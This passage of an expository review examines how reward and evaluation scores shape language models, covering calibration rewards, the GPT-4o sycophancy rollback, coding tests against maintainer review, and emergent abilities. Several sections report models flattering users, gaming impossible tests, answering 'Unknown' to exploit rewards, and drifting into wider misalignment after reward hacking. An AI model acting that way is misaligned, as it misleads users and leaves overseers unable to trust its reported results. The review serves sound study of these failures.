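$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=q^2$$

This is exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues. So a graded reward for confidence is an average of three-valued marks, much as graded overlap in the box-drawing experiment was an average of pass marks.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues ran two experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. In each, they trained one copy of the model on correctness alone and another on both correctness and confidence. One experiment used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The other experiment used 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

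Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence, so zero is perfect. "Other tasks" are question sets the model did not train on. The classifiers are separate models that predict whether an answer is right, and the table shows the better of the two classifiers.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
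|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None (before training) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | Correctness, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
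| | Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The richer reward barely reduced accuracy on the tasks the model trained on, and it greatly improved calibration. When the model was rewarded for correctness alone, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers. This is what one would see if the model claimed to be certain every time. The two figures also match on other tasks.

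The copy trained on correctness never stated a confidence during training, so the difference between the copies might partly reflect the other copy's practice at stating one. Two further results suggest that the reward itself caused most of the difference. Prompting the correctness-trained copy to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing that analysis from the copy trained with the richer reward raised its error only from 0.03 to 0.09.

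A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that stated 62 percent confidence for every HotpotQA answer would have almost no calibration error, and its average squared error would be about 0.235. The trained model's average squared error was only modestly better, at 0.21. Its calibration was far worse on unfamiliar tasks, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

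Damani and colleagues tried to improve the model's reasoning about uncertainty in maths by first training it on 500 worked examples. On other tasks, this version had the best calibration, with an error of 0.18, but its accuracy fell to 43.8 percent, below its starting level. They suggest that it may have forgotten other skills during the preliminary training.

### Rewards that make a wrong answer pay

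The balance between the two parts of the reward matters more than it might seem. Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one when the model states a confidence $c$. If the reward is proper, a model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect at most

$$p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$$

The slope of this expression is $f(p)-g(p)$, because the other terms cancel when confidence is honest. More accurate answers therefore never lower the expected reward if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level.

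Doubling the Brier penalty breaks this condition. At a stated confidence of 0.2, a right answer then scores $1-2\times0.64=-0.28$ and a wrong one $-0.08$. A model that honestly states its chance $p$ of being right scores $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 0.5. On any question where its chance is below 50 percent, it would score higher by deliberately answering wrongly with a confidence near 0. If an unscaled logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, replaces the Brier penalty, that threshold rises to about 65 percent.

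Tan and colleagues tested whether a model learns to exploit these loopholes during training. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B), a smaller model, after training with different rewards on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs and on DeepMath, a set of maths problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
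| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, the model stopped attempting the problems altogether. By the end of training, models with hackable rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which succeeds under the reward because the confidence is perfectly accurate.

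On a different set of maths problems, however, the doubled penalty barely lowered accuracy on the hard problems, which was 31.9 percent, against 32.3 percent when only correctness was rewarded. The model had the same incentive to give up on many of these problems. The incentive makes it possible for training to depart from the goal, but whether this happens depends on details that Tan and colleagues leave to future work.

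A reward can also satisfy the theory and still reduce accuracy. One that combines features of the Brier and logarithmic scores never lets a model gain by answering wrongly, but the model's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell from 53.1 to 33.1 percent when it was used. Part of the reason may be that this reward gives a model little incentive to improve on problems it can barely solve. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.05 to the expected reward under ordinary marking, but only 0.0075 under correctness minus the Brier penalty and about half that under the combined reward.

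Some proper scoring rules penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the first kind tended to be less overconfident than models trained on the second. On one set of maths problems, the reward that penalised overconfidence most heavily relative to underconfidence produced a well-calibrated model, not an underconfident one. Their experiments used three models, all small by current standards, and answers that were either completely right or completely wrong.

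### Announcing the payoffs without training

Developers can also describe the payoffs in the prompt, without changing the model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell a model that it will gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for "I don't know". They also ask for its confidence and add five principles about honesty and evidence. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" when $p-(1-p)>0.4$, so the model should answer only when it is more than 70 percent sure.

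The I-CALM test used PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and made the model guess after each abstention to show what it would have said. Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97 percent of the questions and got 53 percent of those answers wrong. With the I-CALM instructions, it answered 56 percent and got 36 percent of those wrong.

The payoffs changed the model's behaviour, but not enough. If it had accurately estimated its chances of being right and followed the rule, fewer than 30 percent of its answers would have been wrong. Its average score under the announced payoffs rose from about −0.05 to 0.34, but it would have scored 0.4 by never answering.

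For GPT-5 mini, a simpler method did slightly better than I-CALM. The researchers asked for an answer and a confidence, then discarded the least confident answers until as many remained as with I-CALM. Only 32 percent of the remaining answers were wrong. I-CALM did better on the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, and across all three it was 28.7 percent better on average at getting models to abstain when they would have been wrong. Simply permitting a model to say "I don't know" had erratic effects. Llama, for example, then answered only 0.2 percent of the questions.

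### Does marking explain hallucination?

Language models produce false statements before anyone marks their answers, so marking cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues agree, and trace the origin to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They imagine using the model to sort statements, half of them true and half random errors, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. If $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}}$ is its error rate at sorting, then

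$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. Other birthdays don't help a model judge an unfamiliar one, so it is bad at telling true birthdays from false ones and must also make errors when it states them. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once in its training text, a calibrated model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. On this account, later training could teach the model to abstain, but right-or-wrong marking discourages that.

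OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that better models or web search won't fully solve the problem without a change in marking, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, so accuracy will never reach 100 percent. It also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can abstain. Both arguments are sound, but they show only that marking matters for the questions that models still can't answer. Better knowledge would reduce the number of those questions.

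It is much less certain that marking is the main reason hallucination persists. The guessing argument shows which policy is best under a given marking rule, but real models might guess for other reasons. The model that Damani and colleagues trained was already badly overconfident before any right-or-wrong training. But Kalai and colleagues cite measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Models also answer too often when the prompt announces a heavy penalty for wrong answers. This could be a habit from earlier marking, or the models could be unable to judge their chances of being right, and these tests don't distinguish the two explanations.

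Benchmarks influence models mainly because developers use scores to choose data, training methods and finished systems. Developers can resist this influence. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though the model abstained on most SimpleQA questions and scored below an older one. A direct test would be to develop the same model twice, selecting once for accuracy and once for a score that penalises errors, and compare how often the two versions invent facts. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked for OpenAI, tested only whether different marking would make one technique look worthwhile.

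The proposal to state a test's penalty for wrong answers has limits too. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so such a test differs from ordinary use. Marking answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also can't show that a biography with one wrong date is better than one with ten.

There are some signs of change in how developers report results. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence. The *Nature* paper of April 2026 repeats the June 2025 survey of ten major benchmarks and reports no change in how any of them treats "I don't know". This gives no evidence of a general shift, though benchmarks may have changed later in 2026. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues still describe rewarding correctness alone as the usual practice in training.

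## User votes, test suites and checklists as training scores in practice

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model on one score that the researchers could vary. Companies train the systems they sell on several scores at once, and outsiders usually learn the effect of any one score only if the company explains a failure or someone grades the same outputs another way.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT

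On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Developers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company scores each reply during reinforcement learning with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,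 which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's account gives no weights for these signals, but invented numbers can illustrate how two changes that are harmless separately can favour flattery together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while 60 percent of voters approve of the honest reply and 80 percent approve of the flattering one. If training adds $w$ times the approval rate to the main signal, the flattering reply scores higher when $0.2w>0.1$, so a weight of 0.4 is safe. Now suppose another change narrows the gap in the main signal from 0.1 to 0.05, which is also safe if votes don't count. With both changes in place, the flattering reply scores higher at any weight above 0.25, including 0.4.

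It is unknown how much of the flattery came from the votes. OpenAI says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift, but it gives no figure for the effect and calls this an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes votes as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models, so it is unclear how new the added signal was.

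The tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. In an A/B test, a company gives a new model to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one. OpenAI compared the models by votes, preferences between replies and patterns of use. If people vote for flattery, a model trained on votes will do well in such a test because it flatters them. The results of OpenAI's other behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

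OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and planned an opt-in trial phase for users to give direct feedback. In its earlier account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

In this episode, a widely used model departed from its developer's goal while the scores the developer relied on looked good. The rollback doesn't show that the votes were the cause, because it removed every change at once. Retraining the April model without the vote signal, but with everything else the same, would be a much better test of whether they were.

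It is even less clear that the coarseness of a vote mattered. If people enjoy flattery, a rating from 1 to 100 would record their enjoyment more precisely but still reward the same replies. Coarseness would matter if replies pleased many people slightly and harmed a few badly, much as in the earlier example of 60 judges with a slight preference and 40 with a strong one. Even then, a finer rating would reveal the harm only if those few recognised it when they voted. Someone whom a chatbot has just encouraged to quit a job may not recognise it yet, so asking them a month later might help more than using a finer scale.

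### Code that passes its tests

For developers of coding models, tests are a cheaper source of rewards than human votes. In the usual setup, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes, a model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, then changes the code. It earns the reward if the result passes a hidden set of tests. The goal is broader than passing tests. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, into the shared code. They want the change to solve the problem and to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

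METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a small comparison between passing tests and being ready to merge in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The model's code passed all the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

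Four cases are too few to establish a rate. If half of all test-passing submissions were mergeable, four out of four would still be rejected one time in 16. The kinds of fault are more informative. All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and only one got the core function wrong. The other faults were about as common in submissions that failed the hidden tests, so those tests seem to have revealed little about them.

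Mergeability is also a pass/fail measure, but METR also estimated how long a person would need to finish each submission. The average was 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. Although none of the submissions was mergeable, these estimates suggest that the model had done much of the work, and more of it in the submissions that passed. METR describes the estimates as very rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

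A larger study, METR (2026), did use maintainers. Four of them, from three projects, reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The requests addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each request. On average across the five models, the share of problems solved according to the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share with a solution that maintainers would have merged.

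Maintainers also turn down good work, so the researchers included 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of them. Dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 reduces the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. On this basis, maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' test-passing work.

The maintainers also rated how close each request was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100 percent. The human solutions averaged about 90 percent, and around 85 percent of them were rated 80 or higher, so maintainers often rejected human work that they considered nearly finished. When a rating of at least 80 counted as a pass instead, the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests, so strictness about final details cannot account for most of the gap.

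The reasons for rejection show two kinds of failure. Some requests passed the tests without solving the problem, so the tests gave a false pass. Others solved the problem in code that was hard to maintain, so the tests worked correctly but left out part of the goal. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acceptances rose considerably, but so did rejections for failing to do what the request claimed. With Claude 4 Opus, the main change was from requests that failed the tests to requests with poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality.

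Acceptance rose along with test results, so there is no sign here that the goal declines as the score rises. Acceptance improved more slowly than test results, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error of that difference is 5.5. When the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Neither study shows what training on tests does. The researchers compared two ways of grading finished models whose training they did not control, and a model that had never trained on tests could show the same gap. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. Tests can also reject acceptable code. In a small check of submissions that had failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted some for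 only one of 27 problems. But OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution.

### Models that learn to satisfy the tests

A false pass can be accidental, or a model can learn to produce one. According to Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, quoted in a forum post by Taucher (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to write code that satisfies tests without solving the general problem. METR's 2025 study used the same model, but the model could not see the tests, and the reviewers found no submission tailored to them. They also excluded runs in which it had found the original human solution online. Gaming therefore doesn't explain why none of the four test-passing submissions was mergeable.

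Researchers can measure gaming directly by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench*, which *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses, alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the instructions. A program that follows the instructions then fails, and any pass is false. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives the company's results on impossible tasks of two kinds:

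| Task | Instruction against gaming | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model gamed less often in every row. Telling a model not to game the task usually reduced gaming, though Claude Opus 4.6 gamed computer tasks more often with the instruction than without it. These figures come from tasks where no honest answer can succeed, so they don't estimate how often a model games ordinary work. Wahi recommends planting a few impossible items in any evaluation, and treats a pass on one as a warning, not proof of cheating. The item may be ambiguous or the scoring program faulty. The check can also miss cheating, because a model that games selectively may leave the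 planted items alone.

Training can add to the problem, and teaching a model good values first may not prevent it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, that had been through character training, which aims to instil a written set of rules or values. After further training on programming tasks with exploitable tests, the models still gamed held-out tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* found that leading commercial models, studied without their developers' involvement, differed widely in whether, how often and how far they gamed tasks. Some recognised that they were in a test environment and exploited it anyway.

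To follow false passes during training, researchers can mark the same programs twice. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four small models train for 500 steps on 1,461 programming problems. An evaluator with known weaknesses supplies the reward, and a strict one is used only for auditing. If every program that passes the strict evaluator also passes the weak one, the share of false passes is

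$$F=\rho_L-\rho_S$$

where $\rho_L$ and $\rho_S$ are the pass rates under the weak and strict evaluators. If $\rho_L$ rose from 50 to 90 percent while $\rho_S$ rose from 45 to 55, false passes would have grown from 5 to 35 percent of all programs. Both evaluators give only pass or fail, so coarseness can't produce this difference. For the same reason, $F$ gives no information about whether the code is any good beyond passing.

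### Effects beyond the tests

Gaming tests might matter more if learning to do it also makes a model less trustworthy elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers reported that a model trained in programming environments from the company's real training runs began to behave badly in evaluations unrelated to passing tests as it learned to game the tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, which adopts the study's design, explains that the model can learn about the weaknesses beforehand, either from its prompt or from specially written training documents. The Anthropic study is therefore much better evidence of what may follow once a model games its tests than of how often models discover the weaknesses unaided.

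The effect doesn't always appear. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, learned to game their rewards without becoming severely misaligned when trained with reinforcement learning in varied, exploitable environments. By the report's own estimate, these environments were almost certainly less realistic than Anthropic's. Because the two studies differ in models, environments and preparation, they show that serious wider effects are possible but don't establish that gaming makes them inevitable.

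The question became practical in 2026, after Anthropic's models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model they call Hacker-Opus to game its rewards. The version they started from never carried out an unauthorised attack in their tests, and they call reward hacking "a pretty plausible culprit" for the misalignment behind the real incidents. Their caution is warranted, because comparing one model before and after training can't separate the effect of gaming from that of long training in general. Separating the two would require a second copy trained for equally long on tasks whose tests it can't exploit.

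In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage such behaviour, and says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Qi and colleagues agree, and recommend combining better environments and monitoring with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is allowed. The false passes remain, but the model is less likely to learn misconduct from them as a general habit.

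### Checklists marked by another model

Medical advice or a scientific explanation has no test suite, so developers write a rubric, or checklist, for each prompt and have a second model, the marker, apply it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the weighted average from the opening section to include faults. If $g_k$ is 1 when the marker finds that criterion $k$ applies, the reward is

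$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns their points by avoiding them. Suppose a correct diagnosis has a weight of 3, advice on follow-up a weight of 1 and a false claim a weight of −2. An answer with only the diagnosis scores 5/6. One that adds follow-up advice and the false claim scores 4/6. If the checklist omitted the false claim, the answers would score 3/4 and 1, and the second would rank higher.

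Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader to score its answers. The weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones, and the strong grader agreed on 92 percent of both. With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off.

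To see what the model was learning, the researchers looked at the criteria it had newly satisfied since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. The table gives the share of these that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak marker, first check | Weak marker, end of training | Strong marker, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

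The share of wrong credits can rise because wrong credits become more common or because correct ones become rarer. For example, if one period adds 60 correct credits and 40 wrong ones, and a later period adds 20 correct and 40 wrong, the share rises from 40 to 67 percent even though the number of wrong credits added stays the same. Either way, the panel would have refused most of the credit gained late in training under the weak marker. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

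This hurt results on HealthBench, an independent set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with the weak marker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong marker was still improving at the end.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent, the marker gave credit although the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In 35 percent, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29 percent, it accepted content related to the criterion but not what the criterion required. The weak marker made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

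*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes another source of false credit, answers that assert their own correctness. When a model regraded such answers under instructions not to reward the assertions, the scores fell. The paper also reports that after 600 steps of training one model, all eight of its answers received full credit on 41.2 percent of prompts. The checklist score could no longer rank the answers to those prompts, but length penalties and other parts of the reward still could, and the earlier arithmetic showed that even a small extra reward can decide the outcome when the main score ties.

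### Good marking of an incomplete list

Better marking solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from the original model and the model trained with the strong marker. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 points lower for relevance and 0.9 points lower for factual correctness.

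The likely explanation is that the criteria mostly reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Criteria of this kind carried about 90 percent of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or that something is absent carried less than 9 percent. During training, the model's success rate rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent on the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent on the second. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is the theory of omitted features in practice, although the researchers note that their evidence is correlational.

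A second checklist of the same kind may have the same fault. The model trained with the strong marker kept improving on HealthBench's own criteria, three-quarters of which, by weight, also reward answers for including something. But judges who compared answers to HealthBench questions without using a checklist again preferred the original model.

The same limit applies to a warning signal that the researchers propose. They have the model write answers while it can see the checklist, then measure how much less probable those answers are when it sees only the question. This gap shrinks as training makes the model behave as if it could always see the checklist. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel. But the panel's score also depends on the checklist.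 With the strong marker, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the checklist preferred the original model.

The panel is also an imperfect standard, because its members are language models that may all favour short answers. Each main configuration had only one training run. Still, using the strong marker instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.3 points to 1.0 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science.

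Some proposed remedies change the checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair defective criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same checklist. If all criteria have equal weight and the number kept is fixed, this doesn't change the expected score of any answer. The policy with the highest average score is then also unchanged, and features missing from the full checklist still go unscored, so any benefit must come from the path training takes.

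### Telling the causes apart

A checklist score can exceed an answer's real quality because the marker gives false credit, because yes-or-no marks ignore degrees, or because the list omits something. Let $s$ be the score an answer receives and $g$ its quality on the same scale. Let $c$ be the score it would receive if a perfect marker answered the same yes-or-no questions, and $f$ its score if that marker could give each criterion any value from 0 to 1. Then

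$$s-g=(s-c)+(c-f)+(f-g)$$

The first bracket measures false credit, the second coarseness, and the third omitted or badly weighted features. Suppose graders measured all four quantities before and after training and found these averages:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training score, $s$ | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Same questions, marked correctly, $c$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Same criteria, marked correctly by degree, $f$ | 0.50 | 0.65 |
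| Overall quality, $g$ | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Of the 0.40 rise in the score, 0.15 would come from false credit, 0.10 from coarseness, 0.10 from omissions and only 0.05 from better answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured approximations of $s$, $c$ and $g$, but not $f$. Their comparison of markers therefore isolates false credit, but their comparison of judges with and without the checklist can't separate coarseness from omission. For example, a vague mention of a treatment and a good explanation of it may both satisfy "mentions the treatment". If judges then prefer the clearer answer, the checklist has omitted nothing, but its mark is too coarse. METR's reasons for rejection distinguish code that doesn't work from code that is hard to maintain, but they don't show whether finer test scores would have helped.

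This accounting locates the error in one set of answers. Finding out what a model would have learned from a different score takes training runs. Researchers could train four groups of copies of the same model: the first on the ordinary checklist, the second on the same criteria with marks from 0 to 10, the third on the ordinary checklist with a more accurate marker, and the fourth on a checklist with the missing faults added. Each group would need several runs, and people who had not seen the criteria would judge the results. Mahmoud and colleagues have in effect compared the first group with the third. For code, the second group could train on the share of tests passed, or on maintainers' ratings of progress if collecting them were practical. For ChatGPT's votes, the four groups would train with no votes, ordinary votes, graded ratings, and votes collected some time after the conversation.

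The causes can also interact. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, more than a third of the wrong credits went to answers that satisfied only some parts of a criterion, for which the correct mark was 0. Splitting such a criterion into separate questions would make the score finer and remove an opportunity for error. When eight answers tie because the marker has given them all full credit, a stricter marker might break the tie and recover differences that the scale had seemed too coarse to show.

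## How pass marks change what an evaluation shows

Developers also use pass marks to measure finished models, and a pass mark can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others, its pass rate is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Each step right | Whole answer right |
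|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Improving from 50 to 70 percent per step adds less than 3 points to the pass rate, while improving from 90 to 99 percent adds 55. Someone who saw only the pass rate might think the model had learned nothing for a long time and then acquired the skill all at once.

A pass mark on a single graded quality can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the pass rate of a model of size $s$ as $P(Z_s>\tau)$, where $Z_s$ is a continuous score and $\tau$ the pass mark. The more consistent the model's scores are, the more sharply the pass rate rises as the average score crosses the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark for an essay is 0.5, and average quality rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as models get larger. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the pass rate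 goes from 31 to 69 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the same improvement in average quality takes the pass rate from 2 to 98 percent.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, many researchers believed that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

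The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the marking. Their model is the ten-step example with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the steps. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer has $L$ tokens, then

$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^L,\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens}\approx L(1-p)$$

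As models grow, $p$ rises smoothly and the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion, but accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they found that the formula matched the published curves well enough.

They then re-marked the answers that models in the GPT-3 family gave to arithmetic problems. On four- and five-digit answers, accuracy jumped between the smaller models and the largest. The same answers showed steady improvement when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each one. They also kept the all-or-nothing mark but asked many more questions, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent will usually get nothing right on a 100-question test and so look incapable. On the larger tests, every model did better than chance, and accuracy rose smoothly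 on a logarithmic scale.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveyed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, and found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. That figure would be weak evidence if most of the tests used those metrics anyway. The researchers checked more directly with LaMDA, a family of models from Google. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared when they applied the Brier score to the probabilities the model gave each option. They also deliberately chose metrics that made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

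Several replies found jumps that graded metrics don't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at points during their training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance stayed at the level of guessing until the models' error at predicting text fell below a threshold, and then improved. The pattern was the same for accuracy, the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score, so the pass mark wasn't hiding a gradual rise in confidence. But a graded metric for the final answer can still miss progress on the steps before it. If a question requires five facts and a model has learned four, it may still give the right option no more probability than the others.

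*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random choices made at the start of training. It scored their addition without a pass mark, using each model's error on the worst token in an answer. The models still fell into separate clusters. If greater size only raises a model's chance of landing in the successful cluster, average performance over many training runs will rise gradually with size, but a company that trains one large model will see either success or failure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These experiments used small models, and a sudden change during one training run is not the same as a sudden difference between small and large models.

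The debate was still unresolved in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that nobody yet knows which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds that performance on specific tasks sometimes jumps, but that very large jumps look rare when researchers test models at closely spaced sizes. It still advises caution in forecasting.

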